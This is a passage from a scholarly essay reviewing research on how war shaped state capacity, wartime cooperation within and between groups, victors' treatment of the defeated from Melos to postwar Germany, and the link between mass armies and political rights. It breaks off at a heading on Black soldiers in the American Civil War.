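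Schenoni argues that after a war, victory keeps the officers, officials and politicians who built the wartime state in power and makes their policies popular. Defeat discredits them, and citizens turn to those who had opposed the war and the taxes. West Germany and Japan are obvious exceptions after 1945, which Schenoni explains by the Cold War putting both countries on the front line of a new conflict.

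Many specialists doubt that war shaped Latin American states at all. They argue that the region had too few serious wars, and that governments paid for them with foreign loans and customs duties instead of building tax systems. Schenoni answers that about two thirds of the region's wars and military disputes fell in the second half of the nineteenth century, when its states took shape, and that the winners of those wars now rank at the top in state capacity and the losers at the bottom. The pattern is striking, but it rests on a handful of countries. Paraguay, one of the losers, also suffered a demographic collapse, which could weaken a country for decades regardless of what its citizens thought of their officials.

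Schenoni thinks the selection theory fails because weak states often win. This goes too far, since selection only requires strong states to win more often than weak ones.

### From extraction to consent

War clearly contributed to governments' power to tax and command. The combined revenue of the major European powers rose from 214 tons of silver in 1500 to 4,400 tons in 1780, about an eightfold increase per head. Their armies, excluding Russia's and the Ottoman Empire's, grew from 300,000 men in 1550 to more than a million. These figures don't measure whether people paid or served willingly. They often had little reason to, because princes fought many of these wars for their own glory and not for their subjects' safety.

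*No Taxation without Administration* describes a puzzling decline in violent resistance to taxation while taxes were rising. Scholars have credited stronger coercion, better legal systems, more public services and cheaper government borrowing. The decline alone doesn't show which of these caused it, since people stop rebelling both when they are satisfied and when they expect to be crushed.

Better evidence comes from taxpayers who could refuse. After the revolution of 1688, the English Crown accepted much closer oversight by Parliament, which granted it far more money. Gennaioli and Voth cite research showing that countries with representative assemblies typically had higher taxes than countries ruled by princes alone. By the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes had reached 24% of national income, almost three times the French level. An assembly that controlled the next grant could hold a king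 to his promise to spend a tax on defence, whereas an absolute king could make the same promise and then build a palace. Consent through an assembly solved a free-rider problem among the people represented, because each could agree to pay knowing that the others would have to pay too.

Those people were mostly landowners and merchants. Most Britons had no vote, but they paid customs and excise whenever they bought taxed goods. Their cooperation was still largely compliance, and the bargains that exchanged military service for political rights came later.

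Poland had an assembly too, but reforms needed the unanimous consent of its nobles. Poland's revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to 5% of England's by 1780. Its neighbours eventually divided the whole country among themselves.

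## Do people who live through war become more cooperative, and with whom?

Since the mid-2000s, researchers have studied whether war makes people more willing to help one another, which records of the taxes that paid for wars don't show. They have used surveys and simple games played for real money or prizes in countries that have recently been at war. Most of these studies compare people who suffered more violence with otherwise similar people who suffered less.

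These studies measure exposure to war, not selection, but they can show whether people who live through war cooperate more with their own group or with outsiders. If war helped shape human psychology, as models of parochial altruism suggest, people might have evolved to respond to attack by helping their own group more and outsiders less. But such a response would not have to be evolved, because people in danger have good reason to stay on good terms with their neighbours.

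Comparisons between victims and non-victims miss any effect that war has equally on both. If a whole nation becomes more generous in wartime by the same amount, the difference between the two groups stays the same.

### Early results

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed data from 16 studies. These covered Sierra Leone, Uganda, Burundi, Georgia, Nepal, Tajikistan and Israel, along with a survey of 35 countries from central Europe to Mongolia. The studies measured whether people joined local groups, took part in community work, trusted others, voted and followed politics, and how they treated other players in games.

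On an index that combined these measures, people exposed to violence scored 0.07–0.08 standard deviations higher. This is a small difference, like moving from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The effect was larger for community leadership and behaviour in games (both about 0.17), and close to zero for trust.

In games, exposure to war raised cooperation with members of a player's own group by about 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a player from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The effect on cooperation with outsiders was 0.04 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and based on only four estimates. Victims of war seemed to become kinder to their own group without becoming harsher to others.

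### Who was the other player?

The outsiders in these games were seldom enemies. In *Violent conflict and behavior*, Voors, Nillesen and colleagues (2012) studied 35 rural communities in Burundi after a civil war between a Tutsi-dominated army and Hutu rebels. Armed groups had attacked 24 of them. In 2009, about 300 household heads each made six choices about how to split money with an anonymous partner from their own community. The researchers scored these choices from 0 (always taking the most for oneself) to 100 (always giving the partner the most), and the average score was 27.

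Scores were about 1.7 points higher for each additional 1% of a community's population that had died in attacks, so people in a community that had lost 5% of its population would score about 8 points higher than people in one that had lost nobody. But the partner was an unidentified neighbour, so the study doesn't show whether Hutu victims became more generous to Tutsis.

*War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases* (Bauer, Cassar and colleagues, 2014) tested 543 children in Georgia six months after the country's one-week war with Russia in 2008. Each child was paired with either a classmate or a child from another Georgian school. In one game, the child could take one prize and give the partner one, or keep two and give none. Among 7- to 12-year-olds who had not experienced the war, about half chose the equal split, whichever kind of partner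 they had. Among those whom the war had displaced from their homes, 68% chose it with a classmate but only 32% with a child from another school. The sample included only 75 displaced children of this age, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same researchers tested 586 adults in Sierra Leone, whose civil war had ended in 2002. Among those who had been aged 7 to 20 during the war, 32% of the least affected shared equally with someone from their own village, compared with 57% of the most affected. The two groups did not clearly differ in how they shared with people from a distant village. People who had been older during the war showed only weak effects, and Georgian children under seven showed none.

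These experiments found an increased preference for equality, which is different from generosity. In a second game, a Georgian child could choose one prize for each child, or two for themselves and three for their partner. When the partner was a classmate, 25% of unaffected children and 58% of displaced children chose one each, which left both children with fewer prizes. The proportion who were generous in both games did not clearly rise. One girl explained that people sometimes fight if one has more than another. Equal shares might help a group stay together under threat.

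The displaced children seem to have favoured the people they knew. The child from another school was also Georgian, so if the Russian attack had united Georgians as a nation, the displaced children should have shared more with that child too.

In Israel, Uri Gneezy and Daniel Fessler tested 50 older people before, during and after the 2006 war with Hezbollah. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* (Silva and Mace, 2015) reports that the participants lived in one Tel Aviv housing facility and belonged to the same ethnic group. In one game, the first player proposed how to divide some money, and the second could accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. During the war, players rejected more of the low offers.

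In another game, the experimenters tripled whatever the first player sent, and the second player decided how much to return. Live Science's *War's Cost* reports that in peacetime the proportion returned hardly depended on how much the first player had sent. In wartime, first players who sent the full $50 got back 150% of what they sent, while those who sent only a few dollars got back about 25%.

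First players did not make more generous offers during the war. People temporarily became stricter about fairness among themselves. The study had no comparison group outside the war, so something else happening at the same time might explain the results.

In Tajikistan's civil war, neighbours often fought neighbours. In a study that Bauer and colleagues review, villagers played a game with an anonymous partner from their own village, who might have been on the other side in the war. People exposed to violence trusted this partner less, especially where the opposing groups lived side by side. Yet they joined more local groups, where they could choose whom to associate with.

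### Rival groups in Belfast

Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, tested cooperation between groups in real conflict, the Catholics and Protestants of Belfast. They paid residents £5 for answering a survey, then gave 466 of them a chance to donate the money. Each person could give to only one recipient, either the local Catholic primary school, the local Protestant one or the charity Save the Children. The residents did not know this was part of an experiment.

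About 76% gave to their own side's school and 52% to the other side's. Sectarian attacks and threats strongly reduced giving to the other side's school, with the predicted chance of donating falling from 64% for the least threatened people to 20% for the most threatened. Threat had no clear effect on whether people gave to their own side's school. Silva and Mace also dropped more than 800 stamped letters addressed to invented charities on pavements. In neighbourhoods dominated by one religion, passers-by posted about 70% of the letters for the other side's charity where threat was low, but only 30% where it was high.

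These results suggest that conflict can make people less helpful to a rival group without making them more helpful to their own. But the estimates for people's own side are imprecise. They are compatible with either a fairly large increase in donations or a decrease, so the study doesn't rule out an effect within groups.

Silva and Mace repeated the experiment in two of the neighbourhoods during and after riots over the flying of the Union flag from Belfast City Hall. Average donations fell by £1.03 during the riots. Donations to the school on the participant's own side fell most, by £1.23, then rose by £1.04 afterwards. This contradicts the idea that conflict always makes people more generous to their own group, but the evidence is weak. Only 49 people had taken part before the riots, split between three recipients, and the fall in donations to their own side was only marginally significant.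 People willing to open the door to a stranger during a riot may also differ from those who do so in quieter times.

Silva and Mace point out that generosity may not have helped either side in a dispute about flags, housing and schools. Donating to a primary school, for example, doesn't help people defend their streets. The results are therefore a better test of whether conflict makes people generally kinder to their own side than of whether it makes them more willing to fight for it.

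### Helping one's own side without harming the other

In war, helping one's own side often means harming the other, so it is hard to tell which of the two motivates a fighter. The psychologist Gary Bornstein designed a laboratory game between two teams that has the same problem. *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* explains that players can give up money to benefit their teammates, as in an ordinary team game, but their contributions also take money from the other team. Players contributed more in this version than in the ordinary one, but they could have wanted either to harm their rivals or to protect teammates from the other team's contributions.

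In 2008, Nir Halevy, Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv separated the motives by letting players help their own team with or without harming the other. Suppose two teams of three are playing, and a token is worth 2 to a player who keeps it. If she puts it in the first pool, everyone on her team, including her, gets 1, so she loses 1 and her teammates gain 2 between them. The second pool has the same effect on her team but also takes 1 from each of the three opponents. A player who only wants to help her team has no reason to choose the second pool, unlike one who wants to hurt the other team or finish ahead of it.

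Players contributed almost entirely to the first pool. Talking with teammates beforehand increased these contributions but did not make players more aggressive. Loyalty to a group can therefore exist without hostility to outsiders. However, the teams were formed for the experiment and had no history of violence, so we can't infer from the result what people would choose after a rival group had killed their relatives.

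Groups can also leave outsiders unprotected without attacking them. In 2006, Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr reported on a game played by members of indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea. One player decided how to divide money with a second, and a third could pay to punish the first for an unfair division. The third player punished unfairness much more when the victim belonged to their own group, whichever group the unfair player belonged to.

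### What later studies found

*Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló 2025) combined 172 studies from more than 50 countries. The table shows the average effect of exposure to wartime violence on each outcome, first across all the studies that measured that outcome and then across only those with designs closest to an experiment, such as studies that use a sudden attack or an accident of geography.

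| Outcome | All studies | Designs closest to an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Joining social groups | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Political participation | 0.06 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Altruism | 0.05 (not significant) | below 0 (not significant) |
| Trust in people generally | about 0 | about 0 |
| Trust in one's own group | 0.05 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Identification with one's own group | 0.08 | 0.04 |
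| Hostility towards wartime enemies | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Feeling threatened by wartime enemies | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Barceló measured exposure on a different scale from the 2016 review, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable. The early finding that victims join more groups has partly held up, but small studies with striking results may have exaggerated it. After correcting for that, the effect is no longer statistically significant. Hostility towards former enemies remains statistically significant after the same correction and shows little sign of fading with time.

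The newer analysis does not refute the early finding about games with members of one's own group, because its measure of altruism combines many kinds of recipient, including anonymous players, sick families and refugees. An increase in generosity to neighbours could disappear in the average.

The two reviews also disagree about what counts as cooperative. Bauer and colleagues counted rejecting an unfair offer as cooperative, because it enforces a norm, while Barceló counted accepting one as cooperative. Barceló found a decline of 0.09 on a measure that includes such choices, but it was only marginally significant and based on ten studies. The stricter wartime behaviour in Tel Aviv would count as more cooperative under Bauer and colleagues' definition and less cooperative under Barceló's.

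People can join a group without trusting those outside it. FREE Policy Briefs (2025) cites research from Kosovo in which violence reduced trust but increased political participation. Victims' associations and nationalist parties both bring people together, and a survey that only counts memberships doesn't distinguish between them.

### Who was attacked, who stayed and who remembers

Victims may already have been more cooperative than others before the war. People who volunteer to defend a village put themselves and their families at greater risk, and attackers may single out community leaders. The least cooperative people may also leave. If half of a village's 100 people are cooperative and 20 of the others flee, the cooperative share rises to 62.5%, even though no one has become more cooperative.

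In Burundi, Voors and colleagues found that household characteristics such as income and literacy did not predict who suffered attacks. Fewer than 14% of households dropped out between the 1998 and 2007 surveys. But the researchers had not measured how people played the games before the war, and they acknowledge that attackers may have targeted uncooperative individuals. A study of young people abducted by rebels in Uganda dealt with more of these problems by starting from a pre-war sample, tracking the survivors and trying to account for the dead. About five years after their return, former abductees were more likely to vote and to be community leaders, though not to belong to social groups.

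Some early studies measured cooperation only months after the fighting. This is less of a problem for the evidence as a whole, because the median gap between violence and measurement in Barceló's collection was 11 years.

How people remember violence is a more serious problem. Barceló found that violence had a larger effect on joining groups when researchers measured exposure from people's own reports than from records. In Ukraine, Hoch, Pondorfer and Shkola (2025), in *Conflict and social capital*, found that people behaved less cooperatively where records showed more war events, but that people who reported more war experiences behaved more cooperatively. Both measures were associated with lower trust in institutions.

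In an earlier version of the study, Pondorfer, Hoch and Shkola (2024) interpreted the positive result as post-traumatic growth, in which people who survive a trauma come to value their relationships more. Alternatively, people who volunteer or have many friends may see more of the war and know more of its victims. A survey taken during a war can't easily distinguish these explanations.

### Does the danger have to be war?

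Other kinds of hardship seem to have similar effects. Bauer and colleagues found that victims of crime became at least as cooperative as victims of war. In Burundi, people who had recently lived through a severe drought scored almost 12 points higher for generosity, about the same difference as predicted for a community that had lost 7% of its people in attacks. Excess rain and crop disease had no clear effect. So the response may have evolved to deal with many kinds of danger, or people may simply help their neighbours when they expect to need help themselves.

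*Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* reports a natural experiment among Turkish conscripts that helps separate the effect of violence from the effect of needing help. According to the paper, the comparison excludes the practical reasons villagers in a war zone have to cooperate, such as insuring one another against hardship and protecting their homes. Conscripts exposed to armed conflict showed little sign of becoming more cooperative, but they did become more hostile to minorities and more opposed to settling conflicts peacefully. This suggests that the extra cooperation in places like Burundi came from people's need for one another after the violence, while the hostility came from the violence itself.

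## How have victors treated the defeated?

A victorious army has far more power over its former enemies than most people in studies of life after war do, so its conduct is a harder test of whether cooperation within a society extends to outsiders. If the cooperation that war produced led people to treat others well because doing so is right, societies should have treated defeated enemies better as they became more cooperative internally. If it led people only to do what helps their group win, the treatment should have depended on how useful the defeated were, whether anyone could avenge them, and how much of a burden it was to spare them.

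The two accounts often lead to the same prediction, because a captive who can plough is more useful to the victor alive. We can better distinguish between them by looking at cases where the victor lost something by showing mercy or gained something by being cruel.

### Melos and Mytilene

Athens in the fifth century BCE was unusually cooperative for its time. Its male citizens voted on policy, rowed in its fleet and sat on its juries. In 416 BCE it sent an expedition to Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. The historian Thucydides presents the negotiations as a dialogue in his *History of the Peloponnesian War* (translated by Crawley, 1914). The Athenians refuse to discuss justice, which they think matters only between equals in power, so the Melians appeal to Athenian interests. They argue that attacking a neutral will turn other neutrals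 into enemies, and that if Athens ever falls, its conquerors may treat it the same way. The Athenians reply that they worry more about their own subjects, who would see mercy as weakness.

The Melians surrendered after a siege. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and later sent 500 colonists to live on the island. This is close to the war of replacement in the two-village example. Thucydides composed the speeches himself, so they are better evidence of how an Athenian thought such decisions were made than of what anyone said.

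Eleven years earlier, the Athenians had voted in anger to kill every man in Mytilene, a city that had revolted against them. The next day many of them regretted the cruelty of the decision and reopened the debate. Diodotus, who spoke for mercy, argued almost entirely from Athens's own interest. If rebels expected to die whether or not they surrendered, he said, they would hold out to the end, and Athens would pay for longer sieges and capture ruined cities. In Thucydides's account, this argument persuaded the assembly to reverse its decision by a narrow vote, though the Athenians still executed about a thousand men they held responsible.

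When Athens lost the Peloponnesian War in 404 BCE, its people expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians, according to the historian Xenophon. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city. Sparta refused, citing what Athens had done for Greece against the Persians. But a weakened Athens was also useful to Sparta as a check on Thebes, so either gratitude or self-interest could explain the decision.

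### Deportees, slaves and citizens

The Assyrian empire deported an estimated 4.4 million conquered people, plus or minus 900,000 (Radner 2018). The estimate depends on royal inscriptions, in which kings may have exaggerated their achievements. The kings also boasted of flaying and impaling rebels. Yet the Assyrians often moved families together, and in one letter an official promises a group of deportees food, clothes, shoes and oil for the journey.

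Assyria's use of terror discouraged revolt, while resettlement separated possible rebels from their homeland and supplied farmers and craftsmen where the king wanted them. *Aššur's Newcomers* (Creamer, 2025) studies Aššur, a city where Assyria resettled deportees and whose occupied area almost doubled during the height of the empire.

Rome was at least as harsh in the short run. In 167 BCE, after it had won its war against Macedon, a Roman army plundered 70 towns in Epirus and enslaved 150,000 people, according to the historian Livy. But Rome turned far more of the people it conquered into citizens than Athens did. Its Italian allies won citizenship by taking up arms against Rome in 91 BCE. Under the emperors, foreign soldiers usually earned it through about 25 years of service, and slaves formally freed by citizens could become citizens too. In 212 CE the emperor Caracalla extended citizenship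 to almost all free people in the empire. The historian Cassius Dio, who hated Caracalla, thought he did this to collect more taxes.

Rome is the best ancient example of cooperation spreading to the defeated, whose descendants became senators and emperors. It also shows how competition between groups can reward inclusion, since a state that recruits its former enemies can raise larger armies. In Tacitus's version of a speech from 48 CE, the emperor Claudius told the Senate that Athens and Sparta had failed, despite their military strength, because they treated the people they conquered as foreigners. But the same competition rewarded Rome for enslaving people, and the Epirotes sold into slavery in 167 BCE gained nothing when Rome extended citizenship to most free inhabitants of the empire in 212 CE.

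The Nuer, who took much land from the Dinka, would kill some Dinka and absorb others in the same raid, largely according to age and sex. In *The Nuer* (1940), the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described raiders carrying off boys, girls and young women, and clubbing older women and babies to death. Nuer families readily adopted captured boys into their lineages, and captured girls brought their new families cattle when they married. Evans-Pritchard thought that people of Dinka descent made up at least half the population of most Nuer tribes.

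### Did later generations gain?

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris makes the best case for conquest in *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014). He argues that conquerors created larger societies, and that rulers who wanted to tax their new subjects had good reason to stop them from killing one another. The rulers did not need to care about their subjects for this to work. Morris estimates the share of people who died violently as follows:

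| Period | Share of people who died violently |
|---|---|
| Stone Age societies | 10–20% |
| Ancient empires such as Rome | 2–5% |
| Eurasia from about 200 to 1400 CE, when many large empires broke up | 5–10% |
| The twentieth century, including both world wars | 1–2% |

If these figures are right, and if only the number of deaths matters, a conquest could do more good than harm within one generation. Suppose it kills 100 of a region's 1,000 people and reduces the share who later die violently from 15% to 4%. In every later generation of 1,000, 110 fewer people would die violently.

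But the people harmed by a conquest were usually not the ones who benefited from it later. The Melians whom the Athenians killed gained nothing from the safety of later generations on their island, many of whom descended from Athenian colonists. We don't usually think it is acceptable to kill one stranger to make two others safer a century later. If later benefits could justify a conquest, they could justify almost any atrocity that was followed by a stable government. The argument also doesn't justify the worst of what conquerors did, because the safety Morris describes came from policing and taxation after the war, which did not require killing prisoners or selling children. Some European kingdoms grew through marriage and inheritance rather than conquest.

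The figures are also uncertain. The Stone Age range depends on the same disputed skeletons and ethnographies as Bowles's estimate of 14%, and nobody counted violent deaths across the Roman Empire. The evidence is much better for recent decades. *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) found that the risk of dying in battle fell significantly after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. That supports Morris's claim that the world became safer, but new conquests can't explain the decline because conquest had become rare by then. Morris credits the power of the United States, which he compares to a global policeman.

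### Who kills civilians?

Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found two conditions under which states deliberately attack civilians. One is desperation in a long war of attrition, when a government hopes that attacking civilians will save its own soldiers' lives and make the enemy give up. The other is a plan to annex territory, when the invader would rather remove the people living there because they might rebel.

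Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, reached broadly similar conclusions about wars from 1900 to 2003. States intentionally killed more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition or against guerrillas, and when they had expansive aims. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, did not kill fewer, even when both sides had signed. Ethnic and religious differences did not explain the killing either.

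Valentino and colleagues estimated how many civilians each state intentionally killed, while Downes recorded only whether it targeted them. Downes also left out states he judged incapable of killing enemy civilians. Valentino and colleagues think such choices may explain why some of their results differ from his.

Democracy is a useful test, because elections, law and taxation by consent are some of the most developed forms of cooperation within a society. Valentino and colleagues found that democracy made no difference to civilian deaths. *Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes, 2007) found that democracies were more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes argues that the United States and its allies could avoid targeting civilians in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 because they quickly defeated a much weaker army. If so, democracies may value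 restraint but often abandon it when it might make them lose a war.

These studies leave out wars against peoples whom the attackers did not recognise as states. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald, 2023) collected 193 cases of states fighting colonial wars and compared them with existing data on wars between states. The table shows the share of states that targeted civilians.

| | Nineteenth century | Twentieth century |
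|---|---|---|
| Colonial wars | 69% | 87% |
| Wars between states | 6% | 38% |

These figures rose in the same period in which many of these states introduced mass schooling, public pensions and wider voting rights. They should have fallen if restraint towards outsiders grew along with cooperation at home. Some of the rise may be due to bomber aircraft and better records, and the 6% comes from only 35 cases. The gap between the rows is more revealing, because it shows that nineteenth-century governments knew how to fight without attacking civilians and usually did so when they fought one another.

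The level of colonial violence is disputed. Downes found that only 29% of colonial powers targeted civilians, in a set of 84 cases. MacDonald attributes his higher estimate to a larger sample and to recent historical work that has uncovered abuses in wars once considered restrained.

MacDonald found that colonial powers were 18 percentage points more likely to target civilians when their enemies fought as guerrillas. In 1846, for example, the British East India Company exchanged prisoners with the Sikhs, who fought set-piece battles, and British officers praised the Sikhs' courage. In 1855, the Company systematically destroyed the villages of the Santals of Bengal, who fought as guerrillas.

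Colonial powers also attacked civilians more often when they saw them as racially different. MacDonald found this even after controlling for how the powers' enemies fought. A purely strategic account doesn't predict this pattern. Contempt seems to have made colonial powers crueler than military advantage required.

### Prisoners and the fear of reprisal

Prisoners of war differ from civilians in that a government holding enemy soldiers usually knows that the enemy holds some of its own. In wars between states from 1898 to 2003, a typical state had about a 31% chance of abusing its prisoners severely and systematically. The chance doubled in wars of attrition, tripled if the state wanted to annex territory, and more than doubled if the enemy did the same to its soldiers. These figures depend on judgments about historical accounts, and people who independently assessed the same cases agreed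 only about 70% of the time.

Democracies were less than half as likely as other states to abuse prisoners this badly, but they treated civilians no better. Fear of reprisals could explain the difference, because a democracy that fights overseas exposes its soldiers to capture but few of its civilians to attack. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany each shackled some of the other's prisoners, then backed down before the dispute became more violent. The Allies treated German prisoners worse at the end of the war, when Germany could no longer retaliate, although the Allies were also short of supplies.

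Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, rated how well each side in twentieth-century wars followed the laws of war on eight issues, using a four-level scale. In the 947 cases with direct evidence, compliance was full in 41%, high in 32%, low in 21% and absent in 6%. States followed the rules on chemical and biological weapons best and those on civilians worst. In over 90% of cases, the two sides were within one level of each other.

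The two sides may behave alike partly because a long and bitter war could lower both sides' standards. Morrow tried to separate this effect from reciprocity by estimating how each side responded to the other's conduct. He found that reciprocity was strongest when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. In those cases, a state's own compliance fell by about one level when its enemy went from full compliance to none.

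The record on civilians is also poor because civilians are easy to harm and often can't hit back. Anyone with a rifle can kill a villager, whereas soldiers can use gas only if their commanders issue it. When individuals break the rules, the other side may mistake their crimes for policy and retaliate. But Morrow found that the worst violations generally came from government decisions rather than indiscipline.

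Morrow concludes that the pattern does not support the idea that states follow the laws of war out of moral restraint. Democracies behaved better when they had ratified a treaty, but when they hadn't, they behaved worse than other states. Aerial bombing, which no treaty specifically covered, accounted for about a third of that gap. A government that spared civilians because killing them was wrong would do so even without a treaty on bombing. But Simmons points out that comparing states by ratification may understate treaties' influence, because states that never ratified them can also adopt their norms.

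Voters may think about reciprocity much as governments do. Chilton's survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* gives qualified support to the view that democracies comply with the laws of war when they expect the other side to do the same.

### Why did states stop disappearing?

*The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently. Violent state deaths have been rare since 1945. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as state deaths, but neither country lost its territory.

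Fazal attributes the norm against conquest more to strategic interests than to moral progress. The leaders who wrote it into the United Nations Charter had just fought a world war and knew that disputes over land often caused wars. Nuclear weapons then made great-power war far more dangerous, and trade let countries obtain foreign resources without seizing them. Fazal adds that some governments have accepted the norm so deeply that they no longer consider breaking it. Governments can therefore come to believe in a rule they first adopted out of self-interest, though it is hard to tell which motive is at work while the rule still serves their interests.

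The norm against conquest protects states, but not necessarily the people in them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend his borders. Earlier restraint was also selective. Britain signed treaties with Indian states but never set up diplomatic missions in them, a slight that often preceded an invasion. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) describes a practice of non-conquest within nineteenth-century imperialism.

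Researchers disagree about how general the change was. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, studied the developing world and included organisations that governed territory without international recognition. In the chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, he reports that death became less likely after 1945 only for these unrecognised organisations, which is odd if the cause was a norm among recognised states. According to *Dan Altman* (2026), the Dickey Center's notice of his book *Taking Territory*, large conquests have become less common but small seizures of land have continued. Russia's attempt since 2022 to conquer Ukraine is the most serious recent violation of the norm, which Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, describes as crumbling.

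This research also raises a problem for the idea that war selects for strong societies. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that states located between two rivals were especially likely to die, while a state's power was only weakly related to its survival. Lemke found that states that won conflicts did not survive longer. Many states may have disappeared because of their location rather than because their people cooperated too little.

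### Germany and Japan after 1945

In 1945 the Allies had complete power over Germany and Japan, whose armies had killed millions of civilians. Revenge would have been popular and fairly safe. Yet within a decade both countries governed themselves again, except for East Germany, which remained under Soviet control, and some Japanese islands.

Strategy explains much of how the Allies treated Germany and Japan after the Second World War. In 1944 the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, proposed to strip Germany of its heavy industry. The first American occupation orders barred commanders from rebuilding the German economy beyond what was needed to prevent disease and unrest. The United States replaced those orders in 1947, when it wanted a strong western Germany against the Soviet Union. As communists advanced in China, it also dropped plans to dismantle much of Japan's industry. The Soviet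 Union, which had less use for German goodwill, removed factories, took territory and kept prisoners at forced labour for years. Britain and France also used hundreds of thousands of German prisoners as workers long after the surrender.

Moral principle had some influence before the Cold War began. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, told President Roosevelt in 1944 that deliberately impoverishing Germany would be a crime against civilisation, although he also warned that it would lead to another war. In 1945 the western Allies did not massacre or enslave civilians, even though the Germans could no longer retaliate. The Athenians did both at Melos, where they had less to avenge. But by 1945 occupation also took fewer resources than settling colonists as a way to gain security, so the contrast doesn't show how much of the improvement was moral.

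### Restraint that self-interest does not explain

A few victors have publicly expressed remorse when they had nothing obvious to gain from it. The Indian emperor Ashoka conquered Kalinga in about 261 BCE. In an inscription carved on rocks around his empire, he said that 100,000 people had died in the fighting, that he had deported 150,000, and that he now felt deep sorrow. However, he kept Kalinga, and he warned the forest peoples in the same inscription that he still had the power to punish them.

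Morrow searched modern wars for cases in which one side followed the rules, or nearly did, while the other frequently committed major violations. In many of these cases, the restrained side had little ability to retaliate. North Korea, for example, could not retaliate for the bombing of its cities. He found only seven cases, all concerning the treatment of wounded soldiers, in which the restrained side had chosen not to respond. He may have missed others, because when both sides behave well, self-restraint and fear of reprisal can't be told apart. Democracies were also less likely than other states to abuse prisoners severely, even when the enemy had abused theirs, but this may have been because they feared making matters worse.

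The clearest examples of generosity toward the defeated come from individuals. In 1945 the British publisher Victor Gollancz, who was Jewish, asked people whether they would give up some of their rations to feed hungry Europeans, including Germans. Tens of thousands wrote to say that they would. They were a small minority of the country, and most had little to gain from feeding former enemies. In 1946, after these offers, the government began rationing bread, which it had not done during the war, partly because it was sending grain to the British zone of Germany. It had practical reasons to prevent famine and disorder there.

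## When has war won rights for people who had none?

In a large war, a government may depend on people to whom it has denied rights, such as slaves, colonial subjects, women and poor men. If it needs them to fight, work or pay taxes, they can ask for something in return. The rulers Tilly described struck such bargains with taxpayers, and people with little money could also bargain if they were able to fight or make munitions. Defeated people are usually in a weaker position, because the victor can do without their goodwill.

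In *Forged Through Fire* (2017), the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth trace the exchange of rights for military service from ancient Greece to the present. NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy* summarises their argument that medieval lords fought with heavy cavalry and did not need masses of peasants, so they kept power to themselves. Gunpowder weapons required large infantry forces, and rulers had to concede some rights to recruit soldiers. The Claremont Review of Books cites the book's example of the Alpine republics, where defence needed almost everyone and people largely governed themselves.

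Suppose a ruling class would lose 100 by losing a war, and expects that sharing the vote with its soldiers would make it worse off by 20. If the vote would make soldiers fight more willingly and so raise the chance of victory from 50% to 75%, sharing it reduces the expected loss from the war by 25. That is more than 20, so the ruling class agrees. After the war, the soldiers' vote still makes the ruling class worse off by 20 but no longer helps it win a war, so it will take the vote back if it can.

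*War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) argues that forcing people to serve isn't enough, because a mass army is effective only if its conscripts are willing to put effort into fighting.

### Railways and mass armies

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, measured the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. In years of war, the average army had about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century, 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. The share of the population under arms stayed below 2% for the first three centuries, then doubled to 3.4% in the twentieth.

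They attribute the change mainly to railways. Earlier armies had to carry their food or take it from the land they crossed, so an army of millions would soon have starved. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in war, wartime armies were on average 2 million men larger. There was no comparable jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the nation in arms. Mobilisation fell again after 1970, as missiles and guided bombs let states strike from a distance with fewer men.

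The two world wars account for most of the rise, and there were few great-power wars after 1970 to test the fall. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that, with a few exceptions, governments did not lay extra track in expectation of war, which weakens the concern that states that wanted big armies might also have built more track.

Mass armies also shifted more of the tax burden onto the rich. Scheve and Stasavage, in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, studied 20 countries over two centuries and found that giving ordinary people the vote did not by itself lead to high taxes on the rich. Before 1914, top income tax rates never exceeded 10%, Scheve told the Stanford News Service (2016). During and just after the First World War, the top rate rose from 7% to 77% in the United States and from 2% to 50% in France, according to figures quoted by Michigan Radio.

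Scheve and Stasavage explain this as compensation for wartime sacrifice. The state conscripted labour but not capital, whose owners profited from war orders, so Britain's Labour Party also demanded a "conscription of wealth". A review by the Cato Institute accepts the link between mobilisation and taxes but finds the evidence for this explanation thin. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* reports that countries whose factories and other capital had suffered severe damage raised these taxes much less, because they wanted the money invested in rebuilding.

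### Black soldiers in the American Civil War

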